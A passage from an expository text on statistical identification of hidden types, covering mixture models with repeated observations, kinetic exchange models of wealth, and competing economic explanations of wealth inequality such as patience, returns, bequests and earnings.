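Two occasions are generally too few. With two types and yes-or-no outcomes, they supply three equations for five unknowns, whereas three occasions supply seven equations for seven unknowns. To see how the third occasion helps, let S be the table of joint shares for the first two occasions, and let S′ be the part of it due to agents who said yes on the third. Write Π for the diagonal matrix of the types' shares and D for the diagonal matrix of their chances of saying yes on the third occasion. Then S = M₁ΠM₂ᵀ and S′ = M₁ΠDM₂ᵀ. If M₁ and M₂ are invertible,

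S′S⁻¹ = M₁DM₁⁻¹

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the types' probabilities of saying yes on the third occasion. If these all differ, each eigenvector, scaled so that its entries sum to one, gives one type's response probabilities on the first occasion. For Mix A, the eigenvalues solve the same quadratic as before.

In the wealth example's original table of ruined, middling and rich agents, the moderate column was the average of the other two, so the table's Kruskal rank was 2. Three years of data give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, short of the 8 that three types need. Changing the moderate column to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 raised the rank to 3, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 is enough. Three years of data on the same people would then determine the mix and all of M, assuming that luck does not carry over from one year to the next.

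If each occasion has only two outcomes, an analyst can treat several occasions as one. Two yes-or-no answers together have four possible outcomes, so five occasions, grouped as two, two and one, are enough for four types (4 + 4 + 2 = 10). Allman and colleagues use this grouping to show that r types are generically identifiable from 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no occasions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

For eight types, that is 7 occasions, although the earlier rule requires 15 identical rounds. The number is lower because "generically" here lets the types' probabilities vary freely from one occasion to the next. Identical rounds are a special case of measure zero, in which cooperating and then defecting is as likely as the reverse, so the order of actions carries no information. An experimenter who wants to tell many types apart should therefore vary the situation instead of repeating it. But a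 guarantee for all probability values, not just almost all, takes 2K − 1 occasions even when the occasions differ, according to *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018). It also requires that no two types give any outcome the same probability on any occasion.

### Choices on three occasions

These results help with a problem in the study of consumer choice, where Dardanoni and colleagues could not separate attention from unknown tastes using a single snapshot of choices from one menu. They show that the joint shares from three occasions, meaning the share of consumers who make each sequence of choices, generically determine the distribution of attention and also reveal a good deal about tastes.

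Kops and colleagues combine Kruskal's theorem with their matching condition. For each of three occasions, v is the largest number such that any v types could each choose a different option. If the three values of v add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of types, the mix and the types' choice probabilities are generically identifiable. In the canteen, all three types can choose different dishes at every lunch, so the total is 9, above the required 8. A record of three lunches per customer would therefore generically identify the mix, which the sales figures could not, provided that the mix stays the same and each customer's choices are independent given their type.

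Two lunches are enough in the canteen because the analyst knows which dishes each type avoids, though Kops and colleagues are right that two occasions are generally insufficient. Only omnivores buy pies, so the analyst can learn how omnivores choose from what Monday's pie buyers buy on Tuesday. Half of them would buy a pie again in one of the two populations that fitted the sales figures, and a fifth in the other. Since pies make up 10% of sales, omnivores must be 20% of customers in the first case and 50% in the second. After subtracting the omnivores' purchases, the analyst can learn how vegetarians choose in the same way, because everyone left who bought a cheese roll is a vegetarian. The remaining customers are vegans.

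The forbidden dishes also show which type is which. Without such clues, this can stay unclear. In the earlier example, some customers drink tea on cold days and coffee on warm days, and others do the opposite. Three drinks per customer, each from a separate randomly chosen day, would show that 70% of customers drink tea 70% of the time and the rest drink it 30% of the time. But the larger group could be the cold-day tea drinkers, if 70% of days are cold, or the warm-day tea drinkers, if 70% of days are warm.

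### When one round affects the next

All of this relies on an agent's actions being independent given their type. Learning breaks that assumption, and the data may give no sign of it. Imagine a population of identical agents who become more cooperative each time they cooperate. Each agent's chance of cooperating is

(1 + past cooperations) / (2 + rounds played)

Each agent's probability of cooperating starts at one half and rises to two thirds after one cooperation, so a third of agents cooperate in both of the first two rounds. The same fraction do so in a population of unchanging agents whose probabilities of cooperating, q, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every sequence of actions, over any number of rounds, is equally likely in the two populations, so a longer panel does not prevent the accident-proneness mistake of confusing one population with the other.

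Independence also fails when agents react to one another, as they do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, or when past wealth makes future wealth more likely. The analyst can still make progress if the form of the dependence is known. For example, Allman and colleagues apply Kruskal's theorem to hidden Markov models, in which an agent moves at random between hidden states and each action depends only on the current state. With r hidden states and yes-or-no actions, 2r − 1 consecutive observations are generically enough to identify the model.

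Economists have worked most on dynamic discrete choice, where people make a decision each period, such as whether to work, and hidden types differ in how they decide. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found that in a simple case three periods are enough to identify the mix of types if observed circumstances, such as wages, take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough. If today's choice also depends directly on yesterday's, their approach needs six periods. The analyst looks only at agents who took some particular action in periods 1, 3 and 5. Among agents of the same type, choices in periods 2, 4 and 6 are then independent of one another, because a period with a known action separates each from the next.

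Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in how others had used this result. The analyst has to repeat the procedure for each possible previous action, and each repetition lists the types in an arbitrary order. Suppose the analyst learns that after cooperating, one type cooperates again 90% of the time and the other 20%, and that after defecting, one type cooperates 60% of the time and the other 30%. The procedure doesn't show whether the 90% type is also the 60% type. Hu and Shum had dealt with this in 2012 by assuming that the types rank in the same order after every action.

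Higgins and Jochmans need no such assumption, because agents' moves from one action to another link the separate lists. They also need only four periods, or 3 + p if a choice depends on the previous p choices. With yes-or-no actions, their method can handle at most two types with four periods and at most four types with six. In one simulation, they followed 500 agents for four periods. Of these agents, 40% usually switched actions and the rest usually repeated them. The estimated share of switchers had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

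The method works only if agents sometimes switch actions. If each agent tosses a coin once to decide whether to cooperate and then never changes, an observer can never distinguish the population from one in which half the agents always cooperate and half never do.

The types must also behave differently enough. Higgins and Jochmans's main condition of this kind is testable, but Kasahara and Shimotsu acknowledged that theirs was not. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (Bunting, 2024) derives a condition like Kasahara and Shimotsu's from more concrete assumptions. These include a particular distribution for the random part of people's payoffs and some continuous variation in their circumstances. Under these assumptions, a short panel can identify types that vary continuously in several respects, such as a worker's ability in each of several occupations.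 If the number of types is finite, the analyst doesn't need to know it in advance.

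## A wealth distribution that several populations explain exactly

In the earlier wealth example, an agent's chance of being rich depended only on its own strategy. A bold agent had an 80% chance whether its neighbours were bold or cautious. When agents trade with each other, each agent's wealth depends on the whole population, which creates new ways for different mixes to produce the same wealth distribution.

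Econophysics applies the methods of statistical physics to economies. Its exchange models treat agents like the molecules of a gas, with trades in place of collisions and wealth in place of energy. These models are crude, and economists prefer to explain wealth by patience, investment returns and earnings. But the models are simple enough that we can write down exactly which populations produce a given wealth distribution.

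### Trading a fixed fraction of one's wealth

*Pareto Law in a Kinetic Model of Market with Random Saving Propensity* (Chatterjee, Chakrabarti and Manna, 2004) describes a model in which each agent has their own fixed saving fraction. When two agents meet, they pool whatever they don't save and divide it at random. *Analysis of a Model for Wealth Redistribution* (Matthes and Toscani) replaces the random division with an even one.

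This turns each trade into a simple swap. Each agent puts a fixed fraction s of their wealth on the table and takes what the other put down. (Putting 2s of one's wealth into a pot and getting half the pot back has the same result, which is why s must be below one half.) When agent i meets agent j, agent i's wealth changes from wᵢ to

(1 − sᵢ)wᵢ + sⱼwⱼ

An agent's strategy is their value of s, and the strategy mix is the distribution of s in the population.

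A trade changes nothing if both agents put down the same amount. Wealth therefore settles once s times wealth is the same for everyone. If we call this common amount M (a number here, not the table of earlier sections), an agent's final wealth is

W = M/s

Agents who trade only a small fraction of their wealth end up rich. Trading never changes total wealth, so M must equal average wealth divided by the average of 1/s.

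Matthes and Toscani prove that a finite population reaches this steady state from any starting point. They take the gap between each agent's current and final wealth, square it, multiply it by the agent's s, and add up the results. No trade can raise this total, and until everyone has reached their final wealth, some pair of agents can always lower it by trading.

The wealth distribution follows directly. An agent is richer than w exactly when their s is below M/w. Let ρ be the density of s in a large population and P the density of wealth. Differentiating the share of agents richer than w then gives

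P(w) = (M/w²) ρ(M/w)

### Halving every s

For example, three agents could have s = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and an average wealth of 7. The average of 1/s is (10 + 5 + 2.5)/3, or about 5.83, so M = 7/5.83 = 1.2. Dividing M by each agent's s gives final wealths of 12, 6 and 3.

Halving every s, to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, doubles the average of 1/s, so M falls to 0.6 and the agents again end up with 12, 6 and 3. Multiplying every s by the same factor also multiplies M by that factor, so M/s stays the same. Final wealth therefore depends only on how an agent's s compares with everyone else's.

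An observer who sees wealth of 12, 6 and 3 can therefore explain it with any M below 1.5, since a higher M would push the poorest agent's s above one half. The ratios between the agents' values of s are identifiable, but their level is not. The richest agent trades a quarter as large a fraction of their wealth as the poorest, but that fraction could be 10% at each meeting or 0.1%.

Panel data don't help once wealth has settled, because the observer would record 12, 6 and 3 every year. The level can be inferred from wealth data only while wealth is still changing. If all three agents start with 7, a first trade between the agents with s = 0.1 and s = 0.4 moves 2.1 from the second to the first. In the population with halved values, the same trade moves 1.05. An observer who could watch the trades would also learn the level immediately, since everyone puts down 1.2 in one population and 0.6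 in the other.

The result is exact only if agents divide the pot evenly. *Generic features of the wealth distribution in ideal-gas-like markets* (Mohanty, 2006) derives a similar formula for random division, in which an agent's average wealth is inversely proportional to the fraction they don't save. But under random division, each agent's wealth fluctuates around that average by an amount that depends on how much agents save.

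This is easiest to see when all agents are identical. With even division, they all end up equally rich, whatever their s. With random division, the standard deviation of wealth equals the average if nobody saves. If everyone saves 90%, it is only about 19% of the average, according to a formula that Chakraborti, Muni Toke and colleagues (2009) report in *Econophysics* as an excellent fit to simulations. With random division, a snapshot can therefore contain some information about how much agents save. But to use it, the observer has to separate these fluctuations from lasting differences between agents, which is the usual problem with mixtures.

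### Fitting any wealth distribution

The formula W = M/s also works in reverse. Given a wealth distribution P, the distribution of s that produces it is

ρ(s) = (M/s²) P(M/s)

We can explain the wealth of any number of households by giving each one s = M/w, where w is its wealth. For example, if four households own 2, 5, 20 and 100, and M is 0.4, then s values of 0.2, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.004 reproduce their wealth exactly.

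There are few restrictions. Average wealth must be finite, and nobody can have debts or own nothing. The limit on s means everyone must own more than 2M, but the observer can choose M. If some households own almost nothing, a small enough M makes the share that doesn't fit as small as desired. Being able to rescale s therefore also makes it easier for the model to fit.

Researchers have used this freedom to match the real distribution of wealth. Among the richest people, the share who own more than w typically falls in proportion to w^(−ν), a pattern named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A lower ν means there are more very rich people. Düring, Matthes and Toscani (2008), in *A Boltzmann-type approach to the formation of wealth distribution curves*, put the observed range of ν at 1.5 to 2.5.

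Chatterjee and colleagues gave simulated agents saving fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1 and found ν of about 1, which is too low. Mohanty pointed out that a different distribution of saving fractions gives a different tail. If the density of agents who put a fraction x of their wealth into the pot is proportional to x^α near x = 0, then ν = 1 + α.

Patriarca, Chakraborti and Germano, in *Influence of saving propensity on the power law tail of wealth distribution*, produced a more realistic curve by choosing the population's saving fractions by hand. They simulated 100,000 agents, of whom 99% saved nothing and the other 1% had saving fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the resulting distribution was exponential, with a Pareto tail among the richest, as in real data.

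*Quantitative description of realistic wealth distributions by kinetic trading models* (Lammoglia, Munoz and colleagues, *Physical Review E*, 2008) addresses the inverse problem. It finds the distribution of saving that produces a given wealth distribution at all levels of wealth, and does so for two comprehensive sets of real data.

The model could have fitted almost any other data equally well, so such a fit is not evidence that people trade in this way. Quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted disturbances has the same weakness. This is a serious problem for the field, since Düring and colleagues wrote that the only way so far to judge a model was to compare its output with real data.

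A proper test would need a separate measurement of s. The model would then make a risky prediction, that someone with ten times as much wealth trades a tenth as large a fraction of it, so everyone puts the same amount of money at stake. Mohanty acknowledged that this conflicts with real economies, where the rich usually invest more. The model therefore fits the wealth distribution easily but does badly on the prediction that could have supported it.

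Matching a wealth distribution is a harder test for a model that does not allow a separate strategy for every level of wealth. In the yard-sale model, two agents gamble for a fraction of the poorer one's wealth, and without further rules one agent eventually owns nearly everything. Li (2018), in *Inverse Problem for the Yard-Sale Model of Wealth Distribution*, added redistribution, an advantage for the wealthier party and the possibility of debt, and fitted the result to US survey data from 1989 to 2016. With only a few parameters, the model fitted the entire curve closely, and better than the other models Li tried. That is better evidence than a fit with a free distribution of s, but a model with a quite different mechanism might fit as well.

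### Identical agents with random returns

In the exchange model, people are rich because their strategy differs from other people's. *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (Bouchaud and Mézard, 2000) shows that the wealth distribution can also have a Pareto tail when everyone uses the same strategy.

Each of their agents earns random returns on their wealth and also trades with everyone else. Trade pulls an agent's wealth towards the population average at a rate J, and the returns have variance 2σ² per unit of time. All agents have the same J and σ². Average wealth may grow, so let w be an agent's wealth after adjusting for this growth, and let m be the average of w.

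In the steady state, random returns spread agents out exactly as fast as trade pulls them back together. If f is the density of wealth, this balance requires

σ² d(w²f)/dw = −J(w − m)f

Dividing both sides by σ²w²f and writing μ = J/σ² gives

d log(w²f)/dw = −μ/w + μm/w²

Integrating this, and choosing the constant so that the shares add up to one, gives

f(w) = (μm)^(1+μ) e^(−μm/w) / (Γ(1+μ) w^(2+μ))

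where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is an inverse gamma distribution, meaning that 1/w follows a gamma distribution, a common hump-shaped curve for positive quantities. Its Pareto tail has ν = 1 + μ. (Bouchaud and Mézard use the letter μ for this larger number.)

The distribution depends on J and σ² only through their ratio. Doubling both makes everything happen twice as fast but doesn't change the distribution. So, as in the exchange model, a snapshot can't be used to infer how fast agents trade.

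The two models can also match each other. Putting the inverse gamma distribution into the formula for ρ gives

ρ(s) = (μm/M)^(1+μ) s^μ e^(−(μm/M)s) / Γ(1+μ)

This is a gamma distribution with shape 1 + μ and rate μm/M. Neither Matthes and Toscani nor Bouchaud and Mézard take this step, but it follows directly from their formulas. If s has this distribution, agents with fixed but different strategies who trade without luck end up with the same wealth distribution as identical agents whose wealth depends entirely on luck.

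The match is exact except that a gamma distribution has no upper bound, while the exchange model requires s to be below one half. With μ = 1.5, m = 1 and M = 0.05, the average s is about 0.08, and this limit cuts off about 1.5 agents in 100,000. These are the poorest agents, who own less than a tenth of the average wealth. With M = 0.025, the limit cuts off about one agent in 80 billion, too few to make a difference in any real population.

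The same curve can also arise when richer agents trade more often. In *Non-Maxwellian kinetic equations modeling the dynamics of wealth distribution*, Furioli, Pulvirenti and colleagues (2020) assume that agents trade at a rate proportional to w^δ. The steady state is still an inverse gamma distribution, but the power of w in the denominator rises from 2 + μ to 2 + μ + δ. If m is the wealth towards which trade pulls agents, then δ = 0.5, μ = 1 and m = 1.5 produce exactly the same curve as δ = 0, μ = 1.5 and m = 1. A snapshot of wealth therefore can't show whether rich people trade more often than poor people.

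### What would tell these populations apart

In the exchange model with even division, agents' ranks stop changing once wealth has settled. In the model with random returns, agents keep changing ranks even though the overall distribution stays the same. An observer who follows the same agents for long enough can therefore tell the two models apart.

To see how long this takes, let σ² be 0.01 per year, in line with the figure Bouchaud and Mézard consider reasonable, and J be 0.015 per year, so that μ = 1.5. The correlation between people's wealth now and T years later is e^(−JT). After two years it is 0.97, and errors in measuring wealth could easily hide the difference from a perfect correlation. After 20 years it is 0.74.

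Following people in this way still doesn't reveal the level of s in the exchange model unless something disturbs the steady state. Suppose one agent in a large population receives a windfall. At each trade the agent puts down a fraction s of the extra wealth, while the partner puts down the usual M, so the windfall shrinks by a fraction s. The observer can work out the agent's s from how fast the windfall shrinks, multiply it by the agent's usual wealth to get M, and then use M to calculate everyone else's s from their wealth.

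The table compares three populations that have the same wealth distribution, assuming that agents in the exchange model trade once a year:

| Evidence | Exchange, M = 0.05 | Exchange, M = 0.025 | Random returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of wealth | Same curve | Same curve | Same curve |
| Correlation of people's wealth over 20 years | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Windfall left after 20 years, for an agent of average wealth | 36% | 60% | 74% on average |

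The last row would be different for a richer agent. In the exchange model, windfalls last longer for the rich because they have a lower s. With random returns, windfalls fade at the same average rate for everyone. So comparing how long windfalls last for rich and poor people would help tell the models apart, even if the trading rate is unknown.

The original model with random division is harder to distinguish from random returns, because its agents also move up and down. Chatterjee and colleagues plotted individual agents' money over time and found large fluctuations, especially among agents who save a lot. But these agents keep returning to their own averages, so the correlation between their present and future wealth levels off above zero, whereas with random returns it eventually falls to zero. A short panel may not reveal this difference.

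Which explanation is right matters for policy. Bouchaud and Mézard conclude that encouraging exchange reduces inequality. In their model, doubling J from 0.015 to 0.03 raises μ from 1.5 to 3, and the share of people with more than five times the average wealth falls from 1.2% to 0.3%. In the exchange model, doubling every s turns the population with M = 0.025 into the one with M = 0.05, and inequality doesn't change. A government that knew only the wealth distribution couldn't tell which result to expect.

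### Why the exchange model's tail is fragile

Another objection to the exchange model doesn't depend on new data. Matthes and Toscani, who proved many of the model's properties, point out that its Pareto tail depends entirely on the agents whose s is very close to zero. An arbitrarily small change in the distribution of s near zero can destroy the tail.

In the example with M = 0.05, anyone with more than 50 times the average wealth must have an s below 0.001, and fewer than 5 agents in 100,000 have an s that low. If they raised their s to 0.001, nobody would own much more than 50 times the average, and the Pareto tail would stop there. Patriarca and colleagues found something similar in simulations of the version with random division. When they lowered the highest saving fraction in the population, the range of wealth that followed Pareto's pattern shrank, and it disappeared when the highest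 fraction was about 0.92.

The tail can also be an artefact of a small population. If s is spread evenly between 0 and one half, the average of 1/s is infinite, so a very large population has no steady state with positive wealth for everyone. Matthes and Toscani show that as the population grows, with average wealth held constant, nearly everyone ends up with almost no wealth. The change with population size is slow enough to miss in a simulation. By Mohanty's formula for evenly spread saving fractions, the amount each agent puts into the pot falls from 14% of average wealth among 1,000 agents to 7% among a million.

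Agents with a low s also take a long time to reach their final wealth. With one trade a year, an agent with s = 0.001 needs about 700 years to close half of the gap between its current and final wealth. Matthes and Toscani prove that when the wealth distribution has a Pareto tail, the population's distance from the steady state shrinks like t^(−(ν−1)), where t is time. If ν = 1.5, t must quadruple for the distance to halve. Small disturbances could therefore keep a real population away from the steady state indefinitely. That would undermine the inversion too, because s = M/w is correct only for agents who have reached their final wealth.

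Models with random returns don't need such a precise mix of agents. Their tail depends on the ratio of trade to risk across the whole population, and a small change in that ratio changes ν only slightly. Pareto tails occur in many countries and periods, and the exchange model can explain this only if each of those populations happens to have the right few agents with s near zero. This makes random returns the more plausible explanation, although we can't tell the two apart from the wealth distribution alone.

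## Rival explanations of household wealth

Economists' usual models of wealth, which start from what households earn, spend and pass on, have the same problem as the exchange models. Yang and Zhou (2022) point out in *Wealth inequality and social mobility* that many different decision rules can produce the same observed measure of inequality.

In the standard saving model, a household consumes part of its wealth each year, invests the rest and adds what it earns from work. It values next year's consumption slightly less than this year's, with a discount factor β just below one. It can't fully insure against a fall in earnings, so it also saves as a precaution.

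Some households might become much richer than others because they are more patient (they have a higher β and consume less of their wealth), earn more, or get higher returns on their savings. They might also care about leaving bequests. If the satisfaction from an extra dollar falls more slowly for bequests than for spending, richer households save a larger share, and their children start further ahead.

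Hubmer, Krusell and Smith (2020), in *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality*, start with two households that face no risk. If one is slightly more patient, it eventually owns everything, and the other spends all its earnings servicing debt. The same happens if they are equally patient but one earns a slightly higher return. Uncertain earnings prevent this extreme outcome, because poor households save as a precaution and their wages recover after bad years.

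### How patience and returns can replace each other

Suppose each generation of a family keeps a share k of its wealth, earns a gross return R on it and adds earnings y. Wealth then changes from w to

w′ = kRw + y

A household with logarithmic utility values every doubling of consumption equally. If it has no earnings, it keeps exactly the share β, so k measures its patience. Wealth depends on k and R only through their product.

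Two hypothetical populations have the same earnings. In the first, everyone earns a gross return of 1.6 over a generation, but 40% of families keep 90% of their wealth and the rest keep 40%. In the second, everyone keeps 80%, but 40% of families earn a gross return of 1.8 and the rest earn 0.8. In both, the families in each group are redrawn at random every generation, and a family's wealth is multiplied by g = kR, which is 1.44 for 40% of families and 0.64 for the rest.

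The growth factors determine the Pareto tail. Suppose the share of families richer than w is Cw^(−ν) at high levels of wealth, where earnings hardly matter. A family is then richer than w in the next generation if it now has more than w/g. The share of such families is the average of C(w/g)^(−ν), so the distribution stays the same only if

E[g^ν] = 1

Solving 0.4 × 1.44^ν + 0.6 × 0.64^ν = 1 gives ν of about 1.5, which is realistic for wealth. Hubmer and colleagues use the same condition and note that it doesn't matter whether patience or returns make g vary.

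The two populations match at every level of wealth, not just in the tail. Following families over time doesn't help either, because k and R enter as a product in every generation:

| Evidence | Patience differs | Returns differ |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of wealth | Same | Same |
| Wealth of parents and children | Same | Same |
| Gross return over a generation | 1.6 for everyone | 1.8 or 0.8 |
| Share of wealth consumed | 10% or 60% | 20% for everyone |

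### Matching American wealth in different ways

Krusell and Smith began *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998) with a model in which households differed only in their luck at work. The richest 1% held 3% of all wealth, compared with about 30% in US data. They then let households differ in patience too, discounting the future by about 5.9%, 4.4% or 2.9% a year (quarterly discount factors of 0.9858, 0.9894 and 0.9930). At any time, 80% of households had the middle rate and 10% had each of the others, and households kept a high or low rate for 50 years on average. The richest 1% then held 24% of all wealth. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 under complete equality and 1 if one household owns everything, rose from 0.25 to 0.82, close to the 0.79 in the data.

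Such small differences are enough because they compound. Stachurski and Toda (2018), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, solve an example in which households have constant incomes, save at a risk-free rate and may die in any year, so luck affects only how long they live. If the chance of death is 2% a year and the wealth of the most patient households grows by about 1.4% a year while they live, the population's wealth has a Pareto tail with ν = 1.5.

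Hubmer and colleagues, two of whom are Krusell and Smith themselves, later matched US wealth mainly with returns. They gave households at each level of wealth a mix of assets based on Swedish records, in which richer households hold riskier portfolios with higher average returns. One version of their model has no differences in patience. It comes close to the data for the richest 10% and 1% but gives too much to the very richest. The other version cuts the standard deviation of returns on private businesses to 52% of its measured value and lets discount factors vary with a standard deviation of 0.005:

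| Share of wealth held by | US data, 1967 | Equal patience | Less return risk, unequal patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 73.8% |
| Richest 1% | 27.8% | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Richest 0.1% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 8.4% |
| Richest 0.01% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.2% |

The second version fits the top of the wealth distribution better, but Hubmer and colleagues chose its differences in household patience and its return risk partly to match these shares. They describe patience as a residual explanation because nobody has fully reliable measurements of it.

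Benhabib, Bisin and Luo (2019), in *Wealth Distribution and Social Mobility in the US*, give everyone the same patience and explain differences in wealth through returns, earnings and bequests. Each person draws a rate of return and a path of earnings at birth and keeps both for life. The marginal value of consumption c falls like c^(−2), while that of a bequest b falls like b^(−0.6), with the 0.6 estimated. A person who equates the two at the end of life consumes an amount proportional to b^0.3, so someone who leaves 100 times as much consumes only about four times as much. The richest 1% hold 32.5% of wealth in the model and 33.6% in the 2007 data.

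Returns and bequests can partly replace each other too. When Benhabib and colleagues let returns rise with wealth, the estimated exponent for bequests changed from 0.6 to 1.06, which means the model fit with a weaker motive to save among the rich. The richest 1% in the model held 33.6% of wealth, exactly the observed share. But the standard error on the effect of wealth on returns was about six times the estimate, so it is hard to separate the contributions of the two mechanisms with these data. They also acknowledge that random differences in patience would skew wealth in a similar way to random returns. They leave patience out because it is hard to measure, so some of the variation they attribute to returns could be variation in patience.

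### Why earnings alone are not enough

Earnings are the easiest of the four explanations to reject for the largest fortunes. Stachurski and Toda prove that wealth cannot have a heavier tail than income in a standard model where households live forever, can only save in a safe asset, and have constant discount factors. In reality, wealth has the heavier tail, with ν about 1.5, compared with 2 to 3 for income.

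In equilibrium, the interest rate in such a model must be too low to make households accumulate wealth without limit. Very rich households therefore consume more than their interest, and their wealth satisfies

w′ ≤ ρw + y

for some ρ below one. The effect of past earnings on wealth fades over time, so only repeated or exceptional earnings can keep a household very rich. The theorem holds even if some households are permanently more patient than others. To produce a heavier tail, a model needs something more, such as patience that changes, as in Krusell and Smith's model, or households that die, as in the example with a 2% chance of death. Risky returns also work. The theorem therefore excludes one explanation but can't choose between the others.

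Some models match the wealth shares of the rich with earnings alone, by assuming that a few people earn enormous amounts. Benhabib and colleagues mention one in which roughly the top 6% of earners make 40 times the median, although in income data the top 5% average no more than 20 times the median. An analyst with only wealth data could not have rejected that model.

In *Identification and estimation of heterogeneous agent models*, Parra-Alvarez, Posch and Wang (2017) study what can be inferred from a wealth distribution when the standard model is true. Their households all have the same preferences and move at random between high and low productivity at work. In their experiments, the wealth distribution identifies the households' discount rate and risk aversion. It does not separately identify capital's share of output and the rate at which capital wears out. These affect households only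 through wages and the interest rate, so different pairs of values can produce nearly the same distribution of wealth. An analyst who assumes a value for one can estimate the other.

Patience is uniquely identified here because the model excludes differences in patience, returns and bequests from the start. The model also meets the conditions of Stachurski and Toda's theorem. Since earnings in the model have an upper limit, so does wealth, which means the model has no Pareto tail and can't explain the largest fortunes.

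### Wealth across generations

Data on parents and children can expose models that fit a snapshot reasonably well. Benhabib and colleagues removed one explanation at a time and estimated the rest again, using both wealth shares and the chance that children end up in the same fifth of the distribution as their parents:

| | Wealth of richest 1% | Children of poorest fifth who stay there | Children of richest fifth who stay there |
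|---|---|---|---|
| US data | 33.6% | 36% | 36% |
| Full model | 32.5% | 35% | 34% |
| Same return for everyone | 15.3% | 26% | 42% |
| Same earnings for everyone | 25.9% | 56% | 44% |
| Saving rate doesn't rise with wealth | 4.6% | 26% | 36% |

Without differences in earnings, the richest 1% in the model still hold about a quarter of all wealth, but far too many poor families stay at the bottom. Earnings therefore matter for mobility, even though they can't produce the upper tail of the wealth distribution. In the last row, the mobility of the rich is exactly right, but the concentration of wealth is much too low.

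These comparisons show that each part matters within this model, but not that returns matter more than patience, because patience does not vary in the model. As the worked example showed, mobility data can't distinguish returns from patience if the two vary in the same way over time.

Longer family histories do show how long the differences last. In the worked example, once we know a parent's wealth, knowing the grandparent's doesn't help predict the child's, because luck starts afresh in each generation. *Wealth Inequality*, a page of research summaries, describes evidence that in real families grandparents' wealth still predicts their grandchildren's, and that family wealth ranks are correlated across almost 600 years. A simple model with random returns fits the wealth distribution but not these patterns. With persistent differences in returns added, the model fits both, though persistent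 differences in patience could presumably do the same.

### Measuring returns directly

Tax records can narrow the range of explanations that fit. Benhabib and colleagues used no data on returns, so the returns their model implied could easily have differed from measured ones. The model implied an average return of 3.06% with a standard deviation of 2.69%. Fagereng, Guiso, Malacrino and Pistaferri measured returns in Norwegian tax records and found an average of 2.98%, with a standard deviation of 2.82% for the lasting differences between people.

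However, Norwegian returns may differ from American ones, and the model does worse on other comparisons. It implies that the richest 1% save 45% of their income, compared with an estimate of 35%, and that bequests equal 18.9% of GDP, compared with estimates of 2.4% to 4.7%. Gifts during life may account for much of the gap in bequests, but the model's saving motive is probably still too strong.

The Norwegian records also show that average returns rise with wealth. Fagereng and co-authors suggest that some people may be better at investing, while Swedish records suggest that the rich earn more mainly because they take more risk. *Capital Income Jumps and Wealth Distribution* (Benhabib, Cui and Miao, 2024) offers another explanation, in which sudden jumps in capital income thicken the tail of the wealth distribution. Even if returns explain wealth, economists still have to find out why returns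 differ.

### How fast inequality changes

Gabaix, Lasry, Lions and Moll showed in *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016) that when random growth creates the Pareto tail, inequality changes very slowly. This is true whether the growth comes from returns or from patience. In the worked example, a fortune can grow at most 1.44-fold per generation, apart from earnings, so even a family with unbroken luck needs 13 generations to become 100 times richer.

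American wealth inequality has changed much faster. By one estimate, the richest 1% held 27.8% of wealth in 1967 and 41.8% in 2012, although their share fell at first. When Hubmer and colleagues add actual changes in taxes, earnings and asset prices to their model, it reproduces the early fall and the share then rises to 36.5%. Lower taxes on the rich account for most of the overall rise, while asset prices explain much of the timing because rich and poor households own different assets. Fixed differences in patience between households could not explain a fall followed by a rise.

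The model does less well at the very top. The share of wealth held by the richest 0.01% rises from 3.2% to 5.6% in the model but from 3.1% to 11.2% in the same data. Another set of estimates, which allows for differences in returns within each type of asset, shows a smaller rise in inequality, so part of the gap may come from how economists measure wealth.

Benhabib and colleagues also started their model from the wealth distribution of the early 1960s. It came close to the 2007 distribution, but they ran it for 72 years, while the real change took about 45, and it predicted too much mobility.

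### What the rich consume

The strongest evidence against simple explanations comes from comparing wealth with consumption. In *Consumption, Wealth, and Income Inequality*, Gaillard, Hellwig and colleagues (2023) estimate from a US household survey that ν is above 3 for consumption, about 2.2 for labour income, 1.4 for wealth and 1.2 for capital income. Consumption is therefore much less unequal among the rich than wealth is.

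In standard models, consumption among the very rich is proportional to wealth, so the two should have the same ν. Both populations in the worked example fail this test. Making returns more unequal produces enough wealth at the top but far too much consumption.

If consumption is proportional to w^θ, its ν equals the ν of wealth divided by θ. Since ν is 1.4 for wealth and at least 3 for consumption, θ is at most about 0.47. Among the rich, a household with 100 times the wealth of another therefore consumes less than nine times as much. By the same reasoning, its capital income is about 215 times as high, so its rate of return is roughly double.

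Gaillard and colleagues match all four tails with a model in which returns rise with wealth and people value wealth for its own sake. Ordinary precautionary saving also makes consumption rise more slowly than wealth, but they found this effect too weak to explain the gap. They could not tell from their survey whether returns rise because wealth itself brings better returns or because good investors become rich. Administrative records covering much larger fortunes suggest that wealth itself brings somewhat better returns.

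People might want to hold wealth so they can leave bequests, as Gaillard and colleagues note, or for another reason, such as status. Researchers can't distinguish these motives by looking at the tails. But the explanation still affects policy. Gaillard and colleagues find that a government that ignored the tails of consumption and capital income would overestimate the revenue-maximizing tax rate on capital.

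### Recovering risk aversion and patience from portfolios

Household portfolios offer another way to measure preferences. Suppose a household can buy a safe asset and a risky one that earns e more on average, with volatility σ. In a textbook model without labour income, it puts a share e/(γσ²) of its wealth into the risky asset, where γ is its risk aversion. If e is 6% and σ is 20%, a household that puts half its wealth into the risky asset must have γ = 3.

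Patience is harder to recover. The household consumes a share

ψδ + (1 − ψ)(r + e²/(2γσ²))

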